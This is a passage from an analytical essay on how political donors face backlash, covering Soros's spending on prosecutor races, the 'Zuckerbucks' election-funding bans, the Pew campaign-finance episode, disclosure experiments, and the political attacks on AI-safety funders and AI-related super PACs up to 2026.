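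An outside donor could therefore easily dominate a race. In Philadelphia in 2017, Soros spent nearly $1.7 million to support Larry Krasner, more than five times what Krasner's own campaign spent, according to WHYY's *Soros put nearly $1.7 million in Philly DA's race*. In a 2022 primary in Cumberland County, Maine, a committee he funded spent $384,000, five times what the two candidates had raised combined. The winner, Jacqueline Sartoris, received 15,209 votes, so the committee spent about $25 per vote she received. Sartoris could not legally coordinate with the committee and ran a radio ad to distance herself from it. She later told the Portland Press Herald that it was "kind of a bummer I'll never know" how she would have done without it.

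Joshua Marquis, a Democratic prosecutor in Oregon, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2017) that Soros scared him in the same way as the Koch brothers, because so much money from people without local ties "distorts democracy". This is a serious objection to the spending, and it holds even if the donor has no secret plan. A prosecutor who can't tell whether voters or a donor put her in office has a weaker claim to a local mandate.

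Soros-linked groups have spent money in more than 60 district attorney races and won 77% of them, according to Davis Vanguard's *Soros-Backed PAC Spending Reshapes District Attorney Races Nationwide* (2025), which summarises a Washington Post investigation. Capital Research Center's *Deception & Misdirection*, a critical report from a conservative group, puts the spending at roughly $35 million since 2016. Fairshake spent almost four times as much on the 2024 elections alone. As with Fairshake, which backed many safe candidates, the high win rate is weak evidence of influence.

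Opponents soon found that they could run against Soros instead of the candidate he backed. According to The New Republic, the San Diego prosecutor Summer Stephan told voters in 2018 that "Billionaire George Soros has launched a campaign against me", and she won. Opponents later used his name against people with less direct ties to him. When Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, brought charges against Donald Trump in 2023, Trump's allies called Bragg a Soros prosecutor. Soros had given to a group that supported Bragg, not to Bragg's campaign.

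By 2025 the attack had moved well beyond prosecutors. Faulders, Mallin and Thomas (2025) reported in *DOJ official directs prosecutors to prepare probes of George Soros' foundation* that in September a senior Justice Department official sent several US attorney's offices a memo telling them to prepare investigations of Soros's Open Society Foundations. Axios' *Soros v. Trump* (2025) reported that the memo's possible charges included arson, racketeering and material support for terrorism, and noted that Trump had accused Soros, without offering evidence, of funding terrorism. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Philanthropy Leaders Decry Trump’s Order to Investigate Liberal Groups* (2025) reported that Trump also signed a memorandum that week on breaking up groups that the administration accuses of supporting political violence. In May 2026 the foundations pledged $300 million for work on rights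 and economic security in the United States. The Justice Department would not say whether it was investigating them, according to Beaty (2026) in *We will not be intimidated into silence*.

Voters have been less consistent. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Krasner easily won re-election in November 2025. Sartoris won her 2026 primary with 56% of the vote, and the Portland Press Herald (2026) described the race as mostly about her record and morale in her office. George Gascón of Los Angeles, another prosecutor Soros had supported, lost badly in 2024 after a campaign about crime. Soros's support for all three can't explain such different results. Philadelphia and Cumberland County also lean Democratic, so Soros's name, which angers Republicans, may not have hurt Krasner and Sartoris much.

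Critics of these prosecutors often object to their policies as well as their funding. The Law Enforcement Legal Defense Fund's *Justice For Sale* (2022), for example, argues that violence rose after many of them took office. A critique in the House Judiciary Committee's hearing records (2024) makes a similar argument and adds that Soros realised how little it would cost to win these elections. A voter persuaded by the argument about violence might oppose the prosecutors regardless of who funded their campaigns, and that opposition would not be backlash in the sense used here.

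### The "Zuckerbucks" bans

In 2020, local officials had to run a presidential election during the pandemic with limited budgets. To help them, Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, gave $350 million to the Center for Tech and Civic Life and $50 million to another nonprofit, according to Ballotpedia's *Legislation governing private funding for election administration in the United States, 2026* (2026). The center made grants to local election offices, from $5,000 for small townships to $19 million for New York City. Republicans objected that the largest grants went to Democratic areas, although every jurisdiction that applied received money, PolitiFact reported.

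In *Did private election administration funding advantage Democrats in 2020?* (2024), the economist Apoorva Lal and the political scientist Daniel Thompson compared counties that received grants with others that had voted the same way, and at the same rate, in earlier elections. Democratic counties were more likely to apply for and receive grants. But the grants increased the Democratic vote share by only 0.02 to 0.36 percentage points on average, depending on the method, and increased turnout by even less. The largest effect on vote share consistent with their data was 0.58 points.

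Lal and Thompson concluded that the grants probably did not change who won the presidency. Their best estimates of the effect are close to zero, but the upper end of the range isn't trivial, since Joe Biden won Georgia, Arizona and Wisconsin by less than a point each. The study gives strong evidence against a large effect but weaker evidence that there was no effect at all.

The political reaction was much larger than the measured effect. In Wisconsin, the Republican leader of the Assembly hired a former state supreme court justice, Michael Gableman, to investigate the election. Gableman's 2022 report alleged that grants to five cities amounted to election bribery, although a federal judge had refused to block those grants before the vote. Congress also held hearings and considered bills, according to the Congressional Research Service.

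No state restricted private election funding before 2021. By April 2024, 27 did, according to Ballotpedia (2024). Republicans controlled the governorship and both legislative chambers in 21 of those states when the laws passed, and the other six had divided governments. The Center for Election Innovation & Research (2025), which had received some of the private funding, counted at least 29 states with bans or restrictions in August 2025. Movement Advancement Project's *Bans on Private Funding of Election Offices* listed 29 states with bans in July 2026. The number hardly changed between those two counts, probably because Republicans had already passed bans in most of the states they control.

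Some supporters of the bans made arguments that don't depend on the grants having changed the result. In a statement quoted in Ballotpedia's *Laws governing the private funding of elections*, South Dakota's Republican governor, Kristi Noem, said that governments should pay for elections and that private grants could give "big-tech billionaires" unfair influence. Independent experts generally agree that governments should pay. *Public Opinion on Private Funding of Public Elections* (Gaines, Gimpel and Reeves, 2026) found that Americans were wary of private money for election offices and that arguments for and against bans changed their views only modestly. Republican politicians may have made the issue prominent, but they did not have to create this wariness.

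After Wisconsin's Democratic governor vetoed bills to stop the grants, Republican legislators proposed a constitutional amendment banning them, and about 54% of voters approved it in April 2024. Many bans removed a source of money without replacing it. In Pennsylvania, however, a Democratic governor signed a law in 2022 that banned private grants and created a $45 million state programme for election offices.

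Legislators can also target a donor's nationality. Federal law bars foreign nationals from giving to candidates but has generally let them fund ballot-measure campaigns. Ohio banned such funding in 2024 after Republicans complained about groups funded by the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss. By February 2026 only 13 states had no restrictions of their own on foreign election money, according to Ballotpedia's *Foreign funding in elections*.

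### Pew and the appearance of a movement

The Pew Charitable Trusts, a large foundation that later became a public charity, helped pay for the campaign behind the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002. The act banned unlimited donations to national political parties and restricted some election advertising by companies and unions. Pew funded research on campaign money, meetings where experts worked out a narrower set of reforms, and efforts to recruit religious, business and minority groups. *Juice Worth the Squeeze* (2004), an article in Pew's own magazine, praised Pew's "pivotal role".

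Hardly anyone objected until March 2005, when Ryan Sager, a New York Post columnist, wrote about a talk that the former Pew programme officer Sean Treglia had given to journalists a year earlier. Treglia had described funding groups to "create an impression that a mass movement was afoot" and said he had always encouraged grant recipients never to mention Pew. The journalists apparently saw no story in this, but conservative bloggers did, and by the end of the month Fox News had shown parts of a video of the talk, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *In a World of Bloggers, Foundations Can Expect More Scrutiny* (2005).

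Sager called the push for campaign finance reform "an immense scam". He cited figures, repeated in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Campaign Finance Conspiracy*, showing that eight foundations supplied $123 million of the $140 million spent on it from 1994 to 2004. Pew gave more than $40 million of that, and Soros's Open Society was also a donor.

The accusation that Pew had hidden its money was only partly right. Treglia denied it in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Philanthropy and Blogs Can Be a Dangerous Mix* (2005) and apologised for giving that impression. Center for Public Integrity's *Puzzling evidence* (2005) reported that the centre, which received money from Pew, had named Pew as the funder at a 2002 press conference. Sager replied in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations and Blogs* (2005) that he had never denied those disclosures, and quoted Treglia as saying that "if Congress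 thought this was a Pew effort, it'd be worthless".

That remark is the strongest evidence against Pew. A funder can publish every grant and still want legislators to mistake its grantees for independent public demand. It is less clear that anyone in Congress was fooled. A campaign finance lawyer quoted by the Volokh Conspiracy argued that everyone involved knew the subject was technical and interested few voters. The blog replied that heavy media coverage could still have made the support look broader than it was.

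The scandal led to no major inquiry and no law against foundation funding. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (2008), which had spent over $30 million on the same cause since 1986, ended its programme a few years later but described it as a success. The *Citizens United* ruling later struck down the act's limits on corporate and union advertising, for reasons unrelated to Pew. Timing probably protected the foundations. The act had already passed when the story appeared, and neither party had an obvious use for the attack, since a Republican president had signed the act and its best-known sponsor, John McCain, was also a Republican.

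### Does learning about the donor change minds?

Experiments can show how people respond to a donor's name without the party fight that usually surrounds it. Several start from the advantage outside groups have when they run attack ads. Brooks and Murov showed participants the same attack ad with no sponsor, with the opposing candidate as sponsor, or with an invented group, "Citizens for a Better State Government", as sponsor. Washington Monthly (2012) reported that the group's ad helped the opposing candidate more than the candidate's own ad did. It was no more persuasive, but participants thought worse of a candidate who made the attack directly.

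Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015), in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, tested whether disclosing a group's donors removes the advantage its ads can have over a candidate's. They varied whether a fictional ad came from a candidate or a group, whether the group's donors were small or large, and whether participants learned about the donors from a news report or the ad itself. An unknown group's ad worked better than a candidate's until participants learned who had funded the group. After that, the two were equally effective.

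In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?*, Dowling and Wichowsky (2013) tested an attack ad from an unknown group, varying what participants learned about the interests behind it. According to the abstract on Election Law Blog, participants supported the attacked candidate more after seeing information about the donors. Learning only that a group kept its donors secret could also damage its credibility. This matters for 501(c)(4) groups because opponents can criticise their secrecy without knowing who gave the money.

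But people don't seem to be punishing wealth as such, since Ridout and colleagues found that disclosure gave small-donor groups no advantage over groups with large donors. A better explanation is that people give an unfamiliar group the benefit of the doubt until they learn more. Lesenyie's *Reading the Fine Print* similarly found that participants generally treated unknown groups as credible and followed their advice, and that names like "Citizens for Safety" could mislead them. A significant number rejected the same kind of message when it came from a sponsor they distrusted.

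Another experiment found less value in disclosure. David Primo gave more than 1,000 Florida voters different amounts of information about an imaginary ballot measure, some of it in news articles that named the measure's backers. The Institute for Free Speech, which opposes many disclosure rules, presents the result as evidence that disclosure does little to inform voters. The studies don't necessarily conflict, because donors' names may add little when voters can read about the policy itself but more when they see only a thirty-second attack ad from an unfamiliar group.

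These effects are unlikely to decide many elections. Most political ads move few votes, so cancelling part of an ad's effect would usually matter even less. Voters may also miss the disclosure, which participants in an experiment can hardly avoid seeing. A donor's name could do more damage if it became a reason to reject the candidate, as Soros's opponents hope.

A Hungarian experiment gives some idea of how much a famous name can sway public opinion. Viktor Orbán's government spent years attacking Soros, who was born in Budapest, and mailed citizens surveys that linked him to policies it opposed. Hamrak, Jenne and colleagues (2025), in *The public opinion effects of antisemitic elite cues*, imitated those surveys with 2,300 Hungarians. They asked about a range of policies and told participants that Soros endorsed some of them, chosen at random.

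The University of Vienna's *George Soros* found that an endorsement by Soros lowered support for a policy by about 2.6 points among government supporters and raised it by about 1.4 points among opponents. This widened the gap between the two camps by about 4 points, from a baseline of 9. That is a large increase in polarisation, but overall support changed little because the two reactions partly cancelled out. A little-known donor should have a weaker effect, unless a party spends years making the name familiar.

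### Where the penalty falls

The clearest losses in these cases came from officials' actions rather than voters' opinions of the donors. The state bans stopped a whole category of private funding that the public had disliked only in a general way. Zuckerberg also stopped providing such funding voluntarily. In an August 2024 letter to the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, he wrote that some people believed his donations had helped one party and that he did not plan to repeat them. For Open Society, even an investigation that never leads to charges could mean legal bills and nervous partners.

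The Pew story was mostly a dispute among journalists, lawyers and foundation staff. The campaign against Soros reached far more people and became part of Republican identity, but there is little evidence that it turned voters against particular prosecutors. A donor's reputation can still influence politicians when it doesn't sway voters. A legislator who expects a hostile ad about "Soros money" may refuse the donor's help, much as one who fears Fairshake may drop a bill.

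### Scrutiny and conspiracy claims

Questions about money are fair when their answers can be checked, such as how much a donor gave, who received it, what the recipients did, and whether the public could find out. Critics should also be willing to ask these questions about their allies, as Marquis did when he compared Soros to the Kochs. Sager's criticism of Pew met much of this standard because it relied on published grants and a recorded talk, but his charge of a "scam" went beyond the evidence.

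A conspiracy claim treats the donor as the hidden controller of events, and it tends to grow without new evidence. In 2015 Soros wrote that the European Union should accept at least a million asylum seekers a year, a proposal people could reasonably oppose. Hungary's government presented it as a secret "Soros plan" and at one point accused him of wanting to settle 40 million refugees in Hungary, about four times the country's population.

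These claims about Soros often repeat much older ones about Jews. Soros is Jewish and survived the Nazi occupation of Hungary as a boy. Government billboards showed him controlling opposition politicians like puppets, an image in a long tradition of depicting Jews as secret rulers. A 2023 fundraising email from Trump's campaign also showed him as a puppet master. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, said such messages used "antisemitic tropes about Jewish power", according to The Forward's *Trump’s latest fundraising email uses antisemitic imagery*.

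Hamrak and colleagues tested whether antisemitism made the Hungarian attacks more effective. They first showed some participants an openly antisemitic statement, which did not strengthen the effect of Soros's name. But the statement raised participants' reported antisemitism by only about 1.5 points, so this was a weak test. It also can't show whether the government's coded images worked on people who would reject an openly antisemitic statement.

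Some cases are harder to classify. In 2020 a Philadelphia-based group put up billboards in coastal Georgia saying that a candidate for district attorney "is funded by George Soros". The billboard company removed them within a day after local Jewish residents complained, according to The Forward's *Local Georgia race draws Philadelphia cops, Soros and a whiff of antisemitism*. Naming a candidate's donor is ordinary political speech, but a billboard that gives no amount, policy or explanation relies on what readers already believe about Soros, which for some will include conspiracy theories about him.

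## How has the funding of AI safety become a political target?

The attack on AI-safety donors began with newspaper reports in 2023, gained a label in 2025, and reached the president and the Pentagon in 2026. It has changed how the Trump administration talks about AI risk, but there is little sign so far that it has changed votes, laws or the flow of grants. Several of the charges were exaggerated. The best-documented charges came from Transformer, a publication funded in part by Coefficient Giving, the largest AI-safety donor.

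Most critics blame effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Its early causes included malaria and the treatment of farm animals, but many members came to fear that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the movement's main funders. Sam Bankman-Fried, who paid for Protect Our Future, was the movement's best-known supporter until his conviction for fraud.

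### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. Three senators leading the work on AI legislation, two Republicans and a Democrat, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

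Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that the network was drawing lawmakers' attention away from harms AI already causes, such as bias, and that licensing would protect the leading companies from competition. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, saw a conflict of interest because fellows could help write laws in which their funder had a stake. Bordelon noted that Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, that one of its senior staff sat on Anthropic's board, and that its former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president.

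Horizon replied that it had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their views on AI risk and did not steer fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had taken no active part in choosing the fellows, and that rules for the most advanced models would burden big companies more than small ones. Horizon's answer about screening was only partly convincing, because Open Philanthropy had said in an August 2022 document that the programme would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity.

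Federal law lets nonprofits pay for such staff, and other organisations also do so, partly because Congress employs few people who understand the technology. Within days of Bordelon's story, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in a Fortune newsletter that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", although Bordelon had found many of the placements on Horizon's website.

The fellowships continued, and in late 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had hosted a fellow before introducing a bill to give American buyers of advanced chips priority over foreign ones. His office did not answer when asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Other fellows had published essays arguing against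 heavy AI regulation, which is evidence against the idea that the programme demands loyalty.

### RAND and the Biden order

Bordelon's second major report, in December 2023, concerned the RAND Corporation, an American think tank. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that spring to study AI and biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, and a senior researcher, Jeff Alstott, had both worked in the Biden White House. Politico found that RAND staff had supplied substantial drafts for President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, especially for the section that required companies to report how they trained and tested powerful models.

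Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, interviewed Bordelon, who had obtained a recording of a meeting where RAND staff raised concerns about the organisation's AI work. Bordelon also said that Open Philanthropy's grants had a chilling effect, because experts who doubted the focus on extinction did not want to criticise such a generous funder in public. That is plausible, but an outsider can't easily check a claim about people who stay silent.

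RAND said that its rules prevented funders from influencing its conclusions. According to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), its spokesperson described the work as routine because RAND exists to do research and share it. Alstott had been less open about an earlier project, a detailed licensing plan. In April 2023 he told contacts that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff of both parties, and asked them to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND explained that the plan was not yet final.

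Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, demanded RAND's records in September 2024. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he argued that the order contained all six recommendations that Alstott had made to Congress. He also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, and he linked the order to an alleged plan to censor Americans.

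RAND clearly influenced the order, but it is harder to say how much of that influence came from Open Philanthropy's grants. Matheny and Alstott had both worked in the White House and were already prominent in effective altruism. The grants probably gave them more staff and time, while their access came from their careers.

According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Matheny brought Ben Buchanan into the White House from a Georgetown University think tank that Open Philanthropy almost entirely funded. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed the university every month, so no donor was paying for a White House adviser. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior staff.

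### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI began using the courts to find out who was behind its critics. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reports that the company sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits. OpenAI issued them in its lawsuit with Elon Musk, who co-founded the company and later started a competitor. The nonprofits called the demands far too broad and said they looked like intimidation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a small watchdog, said OpenAI wanted his group's communications with journalists and lawmakers.

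The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company was looking for conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. Encode, another subpoena recipient, had supported Musk's side early in the case and had campaigned for SB 53, a California law that makes large AI developers publish their safety plans. Kwon denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 and said it had only suggested ways to align the bill with other standards.

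OpenAI could fairly ask whether a competitor was secretly paying its critics, because the answer would be relevant to the lawsuit and to the public. But it could have asked about money from Musk without asking for letters to legislators. A small nonprofit that receives a subpoena also has to find a lawyer, whether or not Musk funded it. The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, but they continued to worry other nonprofits. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* listed them among the things that had unsettled foundation leaders.

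### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, claimed that a donor-financed "Doomer Industrial Complex" had produced Americans' distrust of AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict AI rules or a halt to development. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to a few people, including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum. By her count, they have put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing the risk that AI could end humanity.

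Weiss-Blatt is right that the field depends on very few donors. But the shared funders and shared language on her map don't prove coordination. And a total that includes research on AI risk is a poor measure of spending on public persuasion. Open Philanthropy replied that it saw both enormous benefits and unprecedented risks in AI, and that it supported nonpartisan work on both.

As evidence that the money had changed public opinion, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in so many ways that this comparison can't show whether a handful of American foundations changed public opinion. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made a better argument against Sacks. He told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, whereas fears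 manufactured by donors should resemble the donors' own.

Adelstein's argument has since become less persuasive. In September 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. But by then the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were giving similar warnings, so the poll can't show that donors changed public opinion.

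Sacks has not applied the same standard to his own side. He backs Innovation Council Action, which does not have to name its donors.

### Who pays the reporters?

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays the salaries of reporting fellows at outlets such as Bloomberg, Time and NBC News. Open Philanthropy is its largest donor, and the Future of Life Institute also contributes. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed the 2025 fellows' work and found that they often wrote about AI safety and regulation. Tarbell replied that neither it nor its donors control what fellows write, and that it chooses fellows for their journalism and understanding of AI, not their opinions.

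The review could not show that the donors had influenced the coverage. The Tarbell fellows wrote about deepfakes, chatbots and self-harm, cheating, and data centres' energy use, all of which reporters without fellowships also cover. A fair test would compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets. Even if the two groups wrote alike, the donors would still be increasing the amount of AI coverage while newsrooms are cutting staff.

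Funding and subject clearly overlapped in one case. A Tarbell fellow wrote the NBC story about OpenAI's subpoenas, and the critics in it included the Future of Life Institute, a Tarbell funder. NBC told its readers about the connection, which is more than many of the political groups in this fight have done.

### Humans First and the $5.9 billion

In March 2026 a group called Humans First brought together left-wing and right-wing critics of AI in a New York church hall. A month later it became a conservative organisation under Amy Kremer, a longtime Trump ally who helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. In May more than 60 Trump supporters, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed the group's letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before their release.

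Humans First grew out of a project at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. Some Trump supporters therefore suspected it was "astroturf", a campaign that rich interests disguise as a popular movement. Kremer told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that Moskovitz had not given to the center for years, that Humans First had separated from it before she joined, and that her group had taken no money from him. The link to the center doesn't show who funds the group now, or explain why Bannon and the other signatories, who had little to gain from pleasing Moskovitz, agreed with the letter.

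The same dispute popularised a calculation by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, that effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic had "deployed" $5.9 billion. According to the group's summary, *The $43 Billion Machine*, $3.9 billion of this was grants from Coefficient Giving. That is apparently everything the foundation has given away, including grants for global health and farm animals. The EA Crux Project's *Longtermist Funders*, a machine-written wiki, puts Coefficient Giving's AI-safety grants at $336 million since 2014. That figure is rough, but even three times as much would be about a sixth of $5.9 billion.

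The total also appears to include over $611 million in political donations. Some of these came from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, who were giving to Democrats long before AI became a campaign issue. If the two categories don't overlap, about $1.4 billion remains for everything else. The other $37.8 billion in the "$43 billion machine" is money that donors have pledged but not yet given. Much of it depends on what Anthropic's founders do with their shares and what those shares are worth when they sell.

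Bull Moose then exaggerated its result in a press release, *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, in which Buzzetti presented the whole sum as $6 billion spent on Democrats and left-wing causes. That description would count a malaria grant as left-wing spending. The summary also includes Bull Moose's count of Moskovitz's political donations, which is $135 million, all of it to Democrats. This should concern AI-safety donors who describe their work as nonpartisan, because it gives Republicans some reason to be suspicious of the policy groups he funds.

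### The administration joins in

In September 2026, after several AI leaders urged slower development, President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world "a hoax". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that its under secretary Emil Michael described the ideology behind AI safety as "pretty dystopian". The criticism was now coming from people who controlled government contracts and policy.

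The administration probably had stronger motives than anger at donors. It wanted to stay ahead of China, and it was already fighting Anthropic, which had sued after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled it a risk to the military's supply chain. Officials could use "effective altruism" as a single name for a company, a movement and a set of policies that they opposed for different reasons.

Republicans in Congress have also asked for investigations, but mostly into foreign money. In July 2026 a letter published by Rep. Gooden's office (2026) asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign-linked groups that campaign on AI, particularly any funding from hostile governments. Nomani and Mizell (2026) reported in *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* that in September the chairmen of two House committees urged the tax authorities to examine China-linked money behind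 opposition to data centres. Residents who object to a nearby data centre have little in common with donors who fear that AI could cause human extinction, but officials who distrust both could easily treat them as one campaign.

The Treasury may pose a greater risk. The New York Post reported in August that officials were reviewing the tax-exempt status of George Soros's Open Society Foundations and other left-leaning groups. In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), senators pointed out that senior executive officials are not allowed to ask the tax authorities to audit a particular taxpayer. The groups the senators listed did not include an AI-safety funder. Neither this review nor the two requests to investigate foreign money is known to have led to a case against an AI-safety funder, but foundations that depend on tax exemption have reason to watch the review closely.

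### Money that voters couldn't trace

Criticism of the Public First network relies much less on guesses about motive. By April 2026, Public First Action, the network's 501(c)(4) group, had passed at least $5.5 million to the network's super PACs. Anthropic was the group's only publicly known donor, and it had barred the use of its gift in federal elections. The $5.5 million must therefore have come from other donors, as Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* concluded, and voters can't find out who they are.

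Public First Action said it does not comment on its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at Berkeley who had openly given $500,000 to one of the super PACs, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". It is standard, but it is awkward for a group that lists accountability and transparency as its first AI policy issue. A secret donation is much less dangerous than a secret flaw in a powerful model, but the argument for disclosure is similar, because secrecy keeps outsiders from checking either one. Some donors may fear retaliation, and that fear looks more reasonable after September 2026, but the group did not give that as its reason.

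The second case was a Democratic primary for the House in Colorado. In June, Public First Action gave $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that works to elect Latino candidates. The fund spent $1 million on advertisements for Manny Rutinel and $1 million against his opponent, Shannon Bird. Neither organisation announced the transfer before the vote, and the filing deadline came afterwards. The fund's online ads focused on immigration, drug prices and voting rights, and did not appear to mention Rutinel's position on AI.

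Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* reports that Public First, when asked, confirmed giving money to Latino Victory Fund. Public First said that it had not paid for any particular ad, that the fund had chosen what to run, and that it expected the fund to report the gift. The transfer was legal, but Shanna Ports, a lawyer at Campaign Legal Center, said that sending money through an established PAC was fairly unusual and resembled other methods of hiding a donor until after an election.

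Public First may have had other reasons for using the fund. The district is about 40% Latino, and groups like Latino Victory Fund can be better at turning out voters. The fund had endorsed Rutinel the previous October, so it did not change sides for the money. But its first ads for him ran only in June, and House Democrats' main super PAC had been discouraging AI groups from spending in the race. Voters would naturally have taken the fund's name to show who was backing Rutinel and why. Experiments on disclosure suggest that knowing who is behind an ad can affect how people judge it, and voters in this race didn't have that information.

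Earlier in the year, Public First had supported California candidate Scott Wiener through someone else's PAC, and the public learned of it well before election day. So the network could have been equally open in Colorado.

Leading the Future has been more open about its donors and less open about where its money goes:

| | Public First network | Leading the Future |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Donors to its super PACs | Six people named by April 2026, but at least $5.5 million came from unnamed donors | Named in filings |
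| Its 501(c)(4) group | Public First Action, which funds the super PACs | Build American AI, which can hide its donors but is not the main election arm |
| What was hard for voters to see | Who supplied some of the money | Which firms made the ads |

In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center filed an FEC complaint against American Mission and Think Big, Leading the Future's Republican and Democratic super PACs. It accused them of routing payments through shell companies to hide how they spent their money (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reported that more than 90% of their spending, over $10 million in 2026 so far, had gone to two Delaware companies registered on the same day. The companies gave mail centres as their addresses. In *Ending the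 Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, the Campaign Legal Center suggested that the real suppliers may have wanted to avoid scrutiny for working against AI regulation.

The complaint alleges a breach of the law, while nobody quoted in the reports on Public First says that it broke any. But the hidden suppliers matter less to most voters than the hidden donors, because the source of the money is a better guide to what a politician's backers will want. Leading the Future was more open about its donors than Public First, though with some exceptions. Build American AI probably has undisclosed donors, and Perplexity, a government contractor barred from spending on elections, gave Leading the Future $100,000 through a legally separate company.

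Transformer's reports on Public First are more credible because Transformer's funder, Coefficient Giving, generally supports the same side of the AI debate as Public First. That funding is also a reason to treat Transformer's criticism of the industry with more care, although this comparison favoured Leading the Future.

### What the attacks changed

Attacks on AI-safety donors have not made the public less worried about AI. Forlini notes that anti-AI feeling appears to have grown since the administration began its campaign. The campaign may not have caused that growth, because data centres, job losses and the companies' own warnings were also in the news.

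The effect on legislation is also hard to find. Congress never passed the licensing system that alarmed critics in 2023, but industry lobbying explains this at least as well as the stories about Horizon. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described a loose lobbying campaign in 2024 by IBM, Meta, Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and others. Ted Lieu, a House Democrat who had once said that AI left him "freaked out", now wanted to know what specific threat a law would prevent. His doubts concerned the evidence for the danger rather than the funding of the people warning about it.

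Direct access to the president seems to have mattered more in the White House than any exposure of donors. Fortune (2026) reported that by May 2026 Trump's advisers were close to adopting several Biden-era AI policies. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg then lobbied Trump against signing an AI order, and that he backed away from it. Kahn also found that much of Trump's movement favoured AI regulation.

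Grants seem to have continued. Tarbell had seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025. The clearest response from a donor came in 2025, when Moskovitz decided to move his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He no longer stands to profit personally from AI-safety rules that help Anthropic, but some conflict remains because his charity will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

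Alliances may be more vulnerable. Within weeks, Humans First gave up on uniting left and right, though Kremer blamed differences in language and methods, not money. Forlini reports fears that the attacks on effective altruism could break the emerging bipartisan agreement on AI rules. A Republican who supports safety testing now risks being accused of backing a Democratic billionaire's idea. Industry donors face a similar problem. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes their super PACs cutting back sharply before the general election as the public turned against AI. Candidates in both parties therefore had reason to worry about AI money from both industry and safety donors.

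## What did AI money achieve in the 2026 US elections?

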